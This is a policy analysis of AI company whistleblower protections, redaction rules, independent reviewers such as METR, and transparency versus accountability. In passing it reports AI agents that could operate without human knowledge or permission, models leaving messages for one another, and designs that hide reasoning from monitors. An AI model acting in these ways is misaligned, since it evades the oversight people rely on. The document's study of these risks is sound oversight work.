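The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy promised that staff could anonymously report possible breaches of the policy. It also promised that no non-disparagement clause would stop anyone from raising safety concerns or disclosing that the clause existed. Allowing people to disclose the clause directly addresses the secrecy that had made OpenAI's agreement so effective. But the promise about non-disparagement clauses doesn't show outsiders who investigates a report or how long that takes, and a full policy should.

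Some companies also let outsiders raise concerns. The AI Whistleblower Initiative mentions public channels at Meta and OpenAI, and argues that companies already complying with European rules could easily extend the same arrangements to the United States.

Some employees don't know their company's whistleblowing policy. In the Initiative's survey, an insider at an American frontier company said they weren't well informed about its procedures and felt uncomfortable asking. Another said they wouldn't contact a regulator without knowing the right person. These are individual answers from a survey still in progress, so they don't establish how common the problem is. But they suggest a practical reason to put the policy on a public website, where employees can read it at home without anyone noticing.

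SB 53 requires companies to notify covered employees of their rights, but doesn't require them to publish their procedures. The Initiative would also make companies test whether their whistleblowing training worked. It suggests that 90% of a random sample of employees should be able to answer 80% of a set of non-trivial questions about their options. A company could publish the result without revealing anything about its models.

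### What the public should be told

The most useful document to publish is the full whistleblowing policy, with old versions and dates. A summary isn't enough, because it can leave out the definitions, which is where the restrictions tend to be. For instance, a company might promise to protect "good-faith reports made through approved channels" but approve only its own internal channels.

The policy should state who investigates. A report about the head of safety shouldn't go to someone who works for the head of safety. Outsiders don't need the investigators' names, but they do need to know which position or outside firm handles each kind of report, who can close a case, and whether the investigator can go to the board without permission.

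Companies should also publish their standard terms on confidentiality, non-disparagement, arbitration and what happens to a person's shares after a dispute, since these could keep someone quiet. Severance agreements are particularly important to include because people sign them when they are about to lose their income and have little time to find a lawyer. OpenAI reportedly checked employees' personal phones in 2026, so companies should publish their rules for such checks too.

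Finally, the company should publish yearly figures. A report with invented numbers might look like this:

| Item | Figure |
|---|---|
| Safety concerns received | 23 |
| Confirmed, fully or partly | 9 |
| Not confirmed | 8 |
| Still open | 6 |
| Median time to close a case | 41 days |
| Longest time to close a case | 160 days |
| Retaliation complaints, past three years | 5 |

Of the 17 closed cases, the company confirmed 9, or 53%. If a rival with similar staff confirmed only 5%, either its employees are raising many mistaken concerns or its investigators are dismissing valid ones. Outsiders should also ask how long the six open cases have been open, because a company can lower its median closing time by closing the easy cases and leaving the hard ones open.

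The law will require only a little of this information to be disclosed. From January 2027, California's attorney general must report each year, in combined and anonymous form, on the employee reports the office has reviewed. This won't cover concerns that employees raise only inside their companies, which may well be the majority.

### What zero reports can mean

A company that received no reports last year might be very safe, or its employees might be afraid to report. Suppose four employees each have a serious concern and decide independently whether to report it. If each has a 60% chance of reporting, the chance that nobody does is 0.4^4, or about 3%. If fear lowers each employee's chance of reporting to 10%, the chance that nobody does rises to 0.9^4, or about 66%.

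| Employees with a serious concern | Chance that each one reports | Chance of zero reports |
|---|---|---|
| None | Not applicable | 100% |
| 4 | 60% | 3% |
| 4 | 10% | 66% |

Suppose an outsider initially thinks the company is equally likely to have no serious problems or to have these four employees. A year with zero reports raises the chance that there are no problems from 50% to about 98% if staff are willing to speak, but only to about 60% if they are afraid.

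Real employees don't decide independently whether to report, which makes the problem worse. If one person loses their job after complaining, all the others may become less likely to report.

The number of reports means little without some measure of how willing people are to make them. Employees could say in a yearly anonymous survey whether they had a serious concern, whether they reported it and, if not, why. An outside organisation should run the survey, because people who are afraid of their employer won't trust one run by the employer.

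More reports can be a good sign. If better training raised the chance of reporting in this example from 10% to 60%, the expected number of reports would rise from 0.4 to 2.4 a year, even though nothing had become more dangerous. Journalists might see only that complaints had increased sixfold, and a company that expects that headline has a reason to keep its reporting channel hard to find. The company should therefore publish the survey alongside the count.

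### How a small number can identify someone

Publishing small counts can also reveal who complained. Suppose a company reports 12 complaints, of which 7 were about security, 4 about testing, and "fewer than five" about retaliation. Readers can subtract 7 and 4 from 12 and learn that there was one retaliation complaint. If only one person left the safety team on bad terms that year, colleagues can probably guess who made it.

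The company has to make at least one other number less precise to protect that person. It could give the total as "10 to 15", merge two categories or combine several years, as the invented report above does for retaliation. Each option hides some information. For example, a three-year total of five retaliation complaints could mean one or two a year, or none for two years and then five in the third, which would be much more worrying. A confidential recipient, such as the attorney general, could see the yearly figures and warn the public about a sudden jump.

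Dates and subjects can identify whistleblowers even when the number of reports doesn't. "One report in March about the virology tests" might narrow the source to a team of six. Listing it under "model testing" in a yearly summary would be safer and nearly as informative.

### OpenAI's dismissals in October 2026

Around 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety employees: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which was investigating the break-in independently. All three had regularly posted about AI safety in the weeks before their dismissal, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026).

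An OpenAI spokesperson told CBS News that the three safety researchers it fired had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (*OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). The company later insisted that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). Forlini notes that OpenAI described a pattern of misconduct but gave no specifics (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026).

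According to reports later in the month, OpenAI had checked the three employees' personal phones. It learned that they had been writing to Ryan Greenblatt, who worked at Redwood Research at the time, on the messaging app Signal, and had set those messages to disappear automatically. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) reported that the company suspected a leak of model designs to an outside expert. It also mentioned the earlier arrest of an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging a room where executives met. The accusation had no reported connection to the three researchers, but it helps explain why the company might have been worried about protecting its secrets.

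The researchers deny leaking anything. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies that they published on 8 October, gave a different account of each case:

- Korbak had been communicating with METR as part of his job, while the company was still working out its policies for the investigation. He says OpenAI told him, verbally and not in writing, that this communication was the reason for his dismissal.
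- Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning possible to monitor. By the letter's account, he did this in discussion with directors and top executives, checked in with his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing documents.
- Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting. She says she asked the IT department to remove it, which it failed to do, and that when she accidentally opened a sensitive message she told the executive within minutes.

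They also denied being the source for The Information's 1 September article about a design that might make Astra harder to monitor. They pointed out that the article had undermined their own work on limiting such designs.

Outsiders don't have enough evidence to decide between these accounts, and both could be partly true. The researchers may have broken a written rule that people at OpenAI had routinely ignored. The disappearing messages don't settle the question, because they are a sensible precaution for people who discuss security and also a good way to hide a leak. Once the messages are gone, neither OpenAI nor the researchers can easily prove what they contained.

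SB 53 would give the three researchers only limited help. They could probably argue that their jobs made them covered employees. But the law doesn't list METR or Greenblatt as recipients, so it wouldn't protect the conversations with them, even about a catastrophic danger. The researchers would have to show that a concern they raised with a listed recipient, such as a manager, contributed to the decision. If they did, OpenAI would have to produce clear and convincing evidence of its own reasons, which it hasn't done in public.

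OpenAI has legitimate reasons to keep personnel files private, but it could still publish the rules it applied and when it adopted them, and ask an independent investigator to report whether it had enforced them equally. With the three researchers' consent, it could publish more. The House Democrats asked for some of this, including what the researchers had shared and whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for talking to safety groups. They wanted answers by 13 November and a promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information.

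Even if OpenAI was right to dismiss all three, leaving the reasons unclear may discourage others from reporting problems. Korbak and colleagues warned that everyone at the company "is left guessing where the line is", and asked it to set out how staff may work with outside safety groups. Koch (2026), writing with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, took the case as proof that voluntary self-policing lets companies share what they like and hide the rest. The dismissals don't prove this, since a strictly regulated company could also fire someone for a real leak. But a regulator could have examined the evidence, whereas here the companies alone decide what the public learns, as Nolan (2026) observed in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*.

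### A warning or a leak

OpenAI had a similar dispute in 2024, when it dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8*, Aschenbrenner said that discussions like his with outside colleagues were normal at the company, and several dozen former colleagues agreed. Two years later, OpenAI and its staff were still arguing about what employees could discuss with outside researchers.

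Under California law, the answer depends as much on who receives the information as on what it is:

| What the employee discloses | To whom | Likely position |
|---|---|---|
| The company skipped a test its framework promised | Attorney general | Protected, even outside the safety team |
| The same skipped test | A journalist | Not protected by SB 53 |
| A catastrophic danger that breaks no rule | Attorney general | Protected if the employee works on safety |
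| The same danger | A researcher at another organisation | Not protected by SB 53 |
| A new model design, with no danger or violation | A friend at a rival company | A leak |

Since 2016, US federal trade-secret law has given immunity to people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only if they do so solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of the law. The immunity doesn't cover someone who reports a danger they don't suspect is illegal.

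Companies have good reasons to protect some information, such as the design of a new model, which could be worth billions to a rival or a foreign government. If every employee could publish anything they decided concerned safety, companies would probably tell fewer employees about the risks, so fewer people would be able to notice a problem.

However, a warning rarely requires disclosing the most valuable secrets. Someone could reveal that a model had become harder to monitor without explaining the design that made it so. OpenAI published that fact about Astra on 3 September, two days after the article that the three researchers denied leaking. A rival might infer from this fact alone that an unusual design was worth trying, but that is a much smaller loss than publishing the design.

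A better law would set different rules for disclosures to officials and disclosures to the public. Employees and contractors could give a designated agency any information relevant to a serious danger, including trade secrets, even if the company had broken no rule. They could go public only if the agency had failed to act within a fixed time or the harm was imminent, and they would have to leave out details that people didn't need in order to understand the danger. This is close to the European directive. It is also close to the fourth promise in the Right to Warn letter, except that a deadline would replace the employee's own judgement about whether the other processes had failed.

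The agency would need staff who can understand a report about a model's training, and would have to earn insiders' trust. In the AI Whistleblower Initiative's preliminary results, very few insiders trusted the government to act on a complex report quickly and knowledgeably. Some European countries fund independent advisers who help people work out whether the law covers their concern before they risk their jobs, and California could do the same.

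Under such a law, if the agency had two weeks to act on a warning that a company was about to release a model despite a serious danger, and had done nothing after a month, an employee could take that warning to a reporter. Giving the reporter the model's training code as well would still be a leak.

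## What is withheld, and how independent reviewers check it

Most transparency proposals would let a company keep its training code secret. People disagree more about test questions, security arrangements and the many smaller facts that companies withhold. When a company redacts a document, removing passages before publishing it, readers can't judge whether the company had a good reason because they can't see what it removed.

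### Reasons for secrecy

Companies have five main reasons to withhold information, and some deserve much more weight than others:

| Reason | Example | Weight | What the company can still publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detail that helps attackers | Questions from a weapons test | High | The score, the human comparison and the test conditions |
| Security of the model | Which alarms protect the weights | High for specifics | The standard it meets and who checked |
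| Trade secrets | The design of a new model | Moderate | Any effect of the design on safety |
| Privacy | A customer's conversations | High, but narrow | What happened, without names |
| Embarrassment | A warning that managers ignored | None | All of it |

Keeping useful detail from attackers is the best of these reasons, but it usually justifies removing a few sentences rather than a whole result. If a model can explain how to make a weapon, biosecurity officials can prepare for that without reading the explanation. Some of this detail also stops being dangerous. For example, once engineers have fixed a flaw in a safeguard, describing it can help other companies find the same flaw in their own safeguards.

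AI companies need less secrecy to stay secure than they might think. METR holds secrets for several AI developers, which makes it a target for thieves, yet its *How we protect confidential information* (2026) lists its main defences, including how staff log in, which devices they can use and how often it audits its security. An AI company could publish a similar list for its model weights and leave out anything that would help someone break in.

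Trade secrets are harder to limit, since almost any fact about how a company trains its models could be one. But a company can often disclose only the effect on safety, as OpenAI did with Astra. METR asked four companies whether their designs let a model reason at length without writing the reasoning down, which would keep monitors from reading it. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) states that none of their most capable models could do this. That answer gave outsiders what they most needed to know about the designs and revealed very little to rivals.

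Companies don't cite embarrassment as a reason for withholding information. Kokotajlo, in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a podcast recorded in July 2026, said that AI companies are secretive "for competitive reasons and for PR reasons". One way to spot secrecy for PR reasons is to check whether the company publishes the same kind of information when it is flattering. If a company published last year's refusal rate for harmful requests but withholds this year's on security grounds, the rate has probably got worse.

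### What SB 53 lets companies remove

According to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a developer may redact what is "necessary" to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. Privacy isn't listed separately, though privacy laws would often justify redactions. The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

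A good description might read: "We removed two sentences about the computing power used in this test because it is a trade secret. They don't affect our conclusion." A company could also write only "Removed: trade secret" and argue that this gives the character of the redaction and the justification for it. The law doesn't require a company to say whether the missing passage matters.

Keeping the original allows a later check, because the attorney general could demand it during an investigation. But SB 53 doesn't require anyone to compare the redacted version with the original when the company publishes. Until somebody challenges a redaction, the company alone decides whether it was necessary.

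The rule also misses much of what companies withhold. SB 53 requires only summaries of risk assessments. Leaving a bad result out of a summary isn't a redaction, so the company doesn't have to describe or justify the omission, although it might break the separate ban on misleading statements. The rule applies only to documents that a company publishes to comply with the law, so it may not cover voluntary ones such as Anthropic's risk reports, which contain far more detail.

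Under Anthropic's own *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company discloses that each redaction in those reports exists and tries to give a brief reason for it. The policy's list of acceptable reasons is open-ended and includes contracts with other organisations. This could be a loophole, since a company can create a reason to redact something by signing a confidentiality agreement about it.

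When Anthropic uses outside reviewers, they get a report with almost nothing removed and publish their opinion of the redactions, including whether any redaction hid something important to a disagreement. This is the best part of the policy because it gives readers a second opinion on passages they can't see.

However, Anthropic has to get a full outside review only if the report covers a model above its threshold for automated AI research and the redactions remove information that a reasonable safety researcher would consider important. Anthropic estimated in August that it was still below that threshold. Since April, its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who help oversee the company, has also been able to request a review, according to Anthropic's list of changes to the policy.

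Anthropic also promises to show the complete report to at least 200 employees, who can object if the public version leaves out something important. Other companies could do the same with little effort or expense. It would work best where employees trust that they can object without losing their jobs.

### One test result, four audiences

Tiered access means giving different groups different amounts of the same information. Suppose a company uses 50 questions to test whether a model can help a beginner fix failed experiments with a dangerous virus. Without safeguards, the model answers 60% correctly, while human specialists average 40%. With safeguards, it answers two and refuses the other 48.

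| Who | What they see | What they can check |
|---|---|---|
| Public | All three results, the test conditions, a harmless sample question and the company's decision | Whether the company followed its published rule |
| Vetted researchers | Scores by topic, harmless questions in the same format and supervised use of the model | Whether the result holds up on similar questions |
| Reviewers | Every question and answer, the version without safeguards and the staff's comments | Whether the test was any good and the public summary is fair |
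| Officials | The reviewers' full report, the threats the model would help with most and the release plans | Whether to step in, and how the model compares with those of other companies |

A one-paragraph public version could tell people the most important fact, that the model outperforms specialists when its mitigations are off, without helping anyone grow a virus. If the company published only "the model is safe with our mitigations in place", the secrecy would protect the company more than the public.

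Reviewers often get less access than the table suggests. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes three levels of access. Black-box access lets outside evaluators question a model and read its answers, sometimes along with its written reasoning. Grey-box access also lets them see some of the model's internal numbers, such as the probability it assigns to each possible next word. White-box access lets them examine all of the model's internal activity and train the model further.

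Outside evaluators usually get black-box access, which makes it easier to miss a dangerous ability. They also get little time. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. That may be enough time to run existing tests, but not to design new ones if the first results look odd.

Deeper access carries risks. An evaluator could use a model's word probabilities to work out its size, or could unintentionally carry know-how from one company to another. Charnock and colleagues think companies can probably manage these risks with methods that other industries already use, such as temporary accounts, supervised reading rooms and logs of who opened which file. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that companies already show secrets to financial auditors and potential buyers under strict terms. A safety reviewer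 seems unlikely to be much riskier than a potential buyer.

### METR's review of four companies

The most ambitious review so far is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May. METR set out to assess the danger from AI agents that companies use internally. It looked at each company as a whole, so it didn't have to wait for a model's release. The review had five steps:

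1. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw text of the models' reasoning.
2. They also answered questions about unpublished matters, such as what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast AI was improving.
3. METR wrote a private report for each company.
4. Each company decided which of its unpublished facts METR could make public.
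5. METR wrote the public report and sent the companies a draft a week before publication. They could comment on it but not block it.

METR concluded that the companies' AI agents could plausibly have started operating on a small scale without human knowledge or permission, but couldn't have kept going against a serious effort to stop them. It expected this danger to grow substantially in the following months.

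At the top of the report, METR stated that the companies had withheld nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report noted it. This statement is valuable because METR had read the missing passages, but readers have to trust its judgement of what was important. METR admitted that it had removed "a number of interesting pieces of color" without marking them, since it mentioned only the redactions it considered highly relevant to the risk.

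A simple improvement would be to mark every redaction and briefly give the reason. METR could still add its opinion that none of them changed the conclusion. If one company made 40 redactions for trade secrets and its rivals made five each, readers would at least know which company to ask to explain the difference.

Until they approved the use of their unpublished information, the companies could also leave the project unannounced. Because the private reports came first, a company could have read METR's findings about it and then dropped out, and readers can't tell whether a fifth company did so.

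If companies can leave a review without being named, the industry could look safer than it is. Suppose ten companies join and three have serious problems. If two of those three drop out after reading their private reports, the public report covers eight companies, only one of which has serious problems. The share with serious problems appears to be 12.5% when it is really 30%. METR could publish how many companies started and how many finished, but there are so few frontier developers that people would probably guess who had left. Before joining, a company should have to agree that METR can name it if it drops out.

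METR also sometimes left out unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. Leaving out weak claims is good practice, but avoiding comparisons makes the findings less useful, because a customer or regulator who learns that one of four companies has poor monitoring will want to know which one.

METR was unusually frank in acknowledging that its need for good relationships with the companies had affected both the design of the project and smaller decisions along the way. One reader commented below the summary that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation." METR also acknowledged that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability".

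METR has published blunt criticism, though. In its May review of Anthropic's section on automated research, METR wrote that it would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had relied only on the evidence Anthropic presented. Anthropic was expected to correct its report, so METR prepared a second review that accounted for the changes. It published both reviews and recommended that readers use the first. Publishing both is good practice, because otherwise a company could correct its report before publication and make it look as though the reviewer had found nothing.

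### When a reviewer knows but can't tell

The Frontier Risk Report covered 16 February to 16 March but came out about two months later. For most of that period, Anthropic's employees were using Mythos Preview, which the public hadn't heard of. Whether or not METR had access to that model, its confidentiality rules would have stopped it from telling anyone.

METR's confidentiality rules are strict. It has six levels of confidentiality and gives each unreleased model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda". Only the researchers working on a model can discuss it. Staff mustn't use unpublished information when commenting on a company, and METR warns in its policy that even confirming it doesn't have access to a model can reveal information. New employees practise answering awkward questions in mock interviews.

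METR needs rules like these, because companies wouldn't share much with a reviewer that leaked. But the rules mean that the outsiders who know most about a company are among the least free to talk about it. If METR had found a serious danger in February, it could have told the company, but it would have needed permission to publish any nonpublic facts behind the warning.

Review contracts should include an emergency exception to confidentiality. If a reviewer believed that a model posed an imminent risk of serious harm and the company did nothing, the reviewer could tell a named government agency within a few days. The company's trade secrets would still be safe from its rivals. The reviewer could also point to the report if the company later claimed that nobody had warned it.

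### Questions nobody thinks to ask

In an essay for the blog Planned Obsolescence, a METR staff member who ran the Frontier Risk Report project described another weakness. METR had to plan its argument before it asked the companies anything, and every question needed an obvious link to the risk of AI acting against its developers' intentions. METR could therefore ask about dangers it already suspected, but it couldn't make open-ended requests, such as "describe your training process in detail", that might have revealed something unexpected.

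A friend of the essay's author compared this to checking a building's security without seeing the blueprints. The inspector can only ask questions like "Are you aware of any doors that might be unlocked?" A helpful and honest manager could answer no because nobody has checked the back door.

The answers also went through lawyers and communications staff before reaching METR. For months, only a few people at METR could see and discuss all of the information. When more colleagues and peers could join the discussion, they quickly thought of new considerations. In a related exercise, a single METR employee tested one company's defences for three weeks and had to hide his reactions in meetings with his manager.

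A small group of reviewers can do as well as a large public readership only if each reviewer is much more likely to find a flaw. In the earlier example, a hundred public readers had about a 70% chance of finding a flaw in a safety report. To match that, three reviewers who could see everything would each need about a 33% chance of finding it. Experts could easily manage that for a familiar problem, but their chance might be close to zero for a problem that nobody on the team has imagined.

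The signs that OpenAI missed before the Hugging Face breach included models leaving messages for one another. A reviewer working from a list of approved questions probably wouldn't have asked about that, but might have noticed it while reading logs. Reviewers should be free to spend part of their time looking at whatever seems strange, without first explaining why it matters.

### Total research transparency

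The AI Futures Project has proposed letting everyone inspect AI development. Its scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, was published on 9 July 2026. Axios' *First look* (2026) summarised it as a plan to delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until 2040. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to slow AI development and check that the other is doing so. *AI 2040* presents the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction. 80,000 Hours reports that its authors give something like it a 5–20% chance of happening.

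Plan A depends on "total research transparency". Planned Obsolescence explains this to mean that everyone could see almost anything an AI researcher can see at work, such as training code or the design of a model. Anyone could also run the same experiments as a company's researchers. The main exceptions are customers' data and the model weights, which the companies' own researchers couldn't see directly either.

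This would solve several of METR's problems. Scientists wouldn't have to justify each question, and could discuss what they found with anyone. Researchers at rival companies, who understand the technology best and have a strong incentive to look for faults, could check one another's work. Governments could use simpler rules, because many experts would notice if a company followed the wording of a rule but ignored its purpose. Companies would also find it much harder to train a model to be secretly loyal to its owners.

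Total research transparency would be extremely expensive for the companies because they would lose valuable trade secrets. The United States would also give up much of its lead over China. Kokotajlo wants other companies and countries to catch up because he fears that a few chief executives will control the most capable AI. People who fear China's government more than they fear the companies will see this as a reason to reject the plan. There is also an older worry that openness speeds up a race.

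Readers of the *AI 2040* announcement on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, raised practical objections. One pointed out that people might use newly published techniques to make existing open-weight models, which anyone can download, dangerously capable. Another noted that publishing all research partly works against strengthening security against hackers, and that nobody could undo it if it proved a mistake.

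The objection about open-weight models is the strongest. Plan A would keep large data centres under observation, so it would be hard to use a published method for an enormous secret training run. But improving an existing model can take far less computing power than training a new one. If a published technique made a downloadable model much better at designing weapons, no government could recall the copies.

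Transparency also doesn't settle what to do about a danger it reveals. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, an essay by a critic who welcomes open AI science, objects that Plan A has no real procedure for deciding what to ban. Under the plan, countries that dislike a piece of research would discuss it and perhaps agree to stop it. If they disagreed, the dangerous research could continue, and the public could follow it in great detail.

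One country would be unwise to adopt total transparency without the rest of Plan A, because it would give away its research and get no slowdown in return. The Planned Obsolescence essay predicts that the world will end up with a more limited system based on outside auditing, and it especially favors assessors who work inside the companies. Companies could adopt part of the idea now by letting a few such assessors read the full training records under a duty of secrecy. This would give up far fewer secrets than total transparency and still allow for some surprises.

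### Who pays the reviewers and who chooses them

Reviewers can lose their independence by taking a company's money, and METR avoids this by relying mainly on donations. A small part of its income also comes from a contract with the European AI Office. METR doesn't accept funding from AI companies or donations from frontier companies' employees, but it does accept significant free use of AI companies' models, which would otherwise be expensive.

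Donations may not be enough as the work grows. METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, has explained that it competes with AI companies for staff. In its *Progress Report* (2025), METR estimated that each of its three main lines of work could use about $5 million in 2026. The total of about $15 million is a lot for a charity to raise, but a 0.15% levy on a single company with $10 billion in revenue would cover it.

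Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) states that Apollo generally asks the organisations it works for to pay a market rate, as clients do in more established industries. Apollo refuses payment that depends on the result, and keeps researchers with a financial interest in a company away from that company's evaluation. These rules prevent the most obvious conflicts of interest, but an evaluator with only a few large clients still has a financial reason to avoid losing one.

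METR's experience suggests that payment is only part of the problem. It took no fee from the four companies but still softened its report because it needed their cooperation. Reviewers also depend on invitations. METR had planned to spend two days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face breach, and could fill gaps in its data only because the company invited it back twice. After reviewing one of OpenAI's safety analyses, Redwood Research encouraged people at AI companies to get in touch if they wanted similar reviews.

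In 2024, METR explained in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that it had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or provided "meaningful oversight or accountability". Its access has improved greatly since then, but companies can still refuse to take part in its reviews.

The choice of reviewer may matter even more than the payment. Suppose a company has a serious flaw, and each of five possible auditors independently has a 20% chance of overlooking it. If the company picks one at random, it has a 20% chance of passing. If it can try all five in private and publish the best result, its chance of passing rises to 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67%, even if every auditor is honest.

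Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors disclose their financial relationships with companies, and that standard contracts make it harder for companies to shop around for an auditor. People moving between a company and an auditor would have to wait before starting the new job. Auditors would share their full reports with company boards and sometimes regulators, while the public would get a summary or a redacted version. Several contributors to the paper work for organisations that evaluate AI, so they have an interest in auditing, but these protections would restrict their own employers.

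The paper also grades audits by how much the auditors take on trust. The lowest of its four levels is the best of current practice, in which auditors still rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest level, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but nobody can do that yet. Publishing the level with every review would stop a company from presenting a brief test of one model as proof that the whole company is safe.

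Anthropic's policy has some of these protections. The reviewer and the people conducting the review can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and those people can't have close personal relationships with its staff. The Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the reviewer. The policy also warns against teams whose "revenue, reputation and success depend entirely on" AI companies continuing to work with them. METR's revenue doesn't depend entirely on AI companies, but much of its reputation comes from access that only those companies can give. GovAI considers Anthropic's risk reports valuable but notes that they still rely largely on what the company reports about itself.

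In a better system, companies would pay into a common fund, an independent body would assign the reviewers, and the law would guarantee them access. A company that disliked a reviewer's private report could correct factual errors and publish a reply, but couldn't quietly leave the review or hire somebody else. Illinois's audit law guarantees access but leaves the company to choose and pay the auditor.

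## Openness to the public compared with accountability to an authority

An auditor may have no conflicts of interest, read every file and find a serious flaw, and still have no way to make the company fix it. Someone else has to act on the finding, which could be members of the public who read about it or an authority that can demand an explanation and punish the company if the explanation is inadequate. People often call both public scrutiny and answering to an authority "accountability", but a company can face either one without the other.

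### What accountability requires

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens, a professor of public administration at Utrecht University, calls accountability "one of those golden concepts that no one can be against". He wanted a definition narrow enough to determine whether an official or organisation is accountable at all. He defines accountability as a relationship between an actor, such as a company, and a forum, such as a court, a parliament or an audit office. The actor must explain and justify its conduct to the forum, which can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

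The consequences can be a fine, a ruined career or a veto over the actor's decision. The forum doesn't have to impose them itself. For example, an ombudsman can usually only expose a fault, but parliament can then pressure the minister responsible. If no consequences are possible, the actor is only supplying information.

Transparency gives a forum something to work with, but Bovens doesn't count it as accountability, because no particular forum has to examine what an organisation publishes. A company that puts a 240-page system card online has explained itself to everyone in general, and no reader is entitled to a reply. Here is how four arrangements for AI compare:

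| Arrangement | Must the company explain itself? | Can anyone make it answer questions? | Possible consequences | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's risk reports | Only under its own policy | No | Bad publicity | Most of the report |
| California's summaries of internal risk | Yes | Not the office that receives them | A lawsuit if the company doesn't send them | Nothing |
| Reports to the European AI Office | Yes | Yes | Large fines | Summaries, sometimes |
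| White House accord of September 2026 | It has promised to | Its own board | None stated | No promised reports |

Anthropic's risk reports inform the public but mostly don't make the company accountable to an authority, since it wrote the duty to publish them and could repeal it. The European arrangement is closer to making companies answer to an authority without informing the public. California's summaries provide little openness or accountability.

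Bovens treats accountability as something that happens after the fact, although the prospect of it can make people behave better beforehand. This limits its value for AI, because a fine is little use if a model has already helped somebody start an epidemic. For the worst dangers, an authority would need the veto that Bovens lists among the possible consequences, and would have to exercise it before the company released the model or used it internally.

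### Publishing without revealing much

Fox (2007), in *The Uncertain Relationship between Transparency and Accountability*, distinguishes "clear" transparency, which gives people reliable information about how an institution behaves, from "opaque" transparency, which doesn't reveal what the institution does. "We tested the model extensively before release" is opaque, while "We planned twelve tests, finished ten and released the model anyway" is clear enough that a journalist could follow up on it.

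Fox divides accountability in a similar way, calling it soft if an institution only has to give answers and hard if consequences can follow. Clear transparency doesn't automatically produce hard accountability. Transparency works partly through shame, and Fox warns that shameless people may not mind exposure. A watchdog group used xAI's published figures to show that an xAI model had exceeded the company's own limit on lying. xAI replied that the limit didn't apply to that model, and the public had no way to get more than that answer.

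The philosopher Onora O'Neill argued in her 2002 Reith Lectures, *A Question of Trust*, that deception damages trust more than secrecy does, and that openness may do little to prevent deception. A company can mislead people with a published document as easily as with a private one, and staff who expect the public to read their words may write evasively. If readers can't check what a company publishes, having more information gives them no better reason to believe it.

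Her criticism is strongest where a company reports on itself and outsiders can't repeat the test. It is weaker where outsiders can check the company's claims against other evidence, as Reed and colleagues did when they compared Google's virology scores with published scores for human experts.

O'Neill was equally critical of the targets and audits that British governments used to try to hold doctors and teachers to account. She thought these encouraged people to serve the targets instead of their patients and pupils, and preferred judgement by independent people with enough time and experience to assess the work. By that standard, an AI regulator that only checked whether developers had submitted each document would be little more useful than a system card that nobody reads.

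### Kokotajlo's argument against secret development

Daniel Kokotajlo's 2025 article for the AI Futures Project gives a reason to doubt that government oversight would be enough. It concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. His argument has five steps:

1. A company could keep AGI secret for months while using it to build even more capable systems.
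2. Only a few people would judge whether those systems were safe.
3. These people would have strong reasons to decide that they were.
4. Briefing the White House would make it a participant in the project and not a check on it.
5. The public therefore needs to see what the systems can do and how the company is judging them.

Kokotajlo expects company leaders to want to keep AGI secret because they would fear a public backlash, faster competitors and a government that might shut them down. Since he wrote, companies have been more open about their strongest models than this suggests. Anthropic described Model 2 while keeping it for internal use, and OpenAI warned people about Astra 27 days before releasing it. But Mythos Preview was in use for a month before outsiders learned of it through a leak. These cases suggest a company could keep a model secret for weeks or a few months, which could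 be long enough to matter if AI was doing the research. Kokotajlo says he would be wrong if an AGI had to learn from millions of conversations with customers, because nobody could hide that.

He predicts that a few dozen people would check whether the AI was trustworthy, and that a similarly small group of executives and officials would read their reports. Checking is already somewhat wider than that, because companies have let in reviewers such as METR and at least 200 Anthropic employees can read the company's full risk reports. But a small group still makes the final decision, as he feared. His examples also go well beyond safety tests, and include whether the AI should help the company's lawyers win lawsuits and whose side it should take if the company and the government disagree. Outside reviewers of dangerous capabilities may never see how a company answers these questions.

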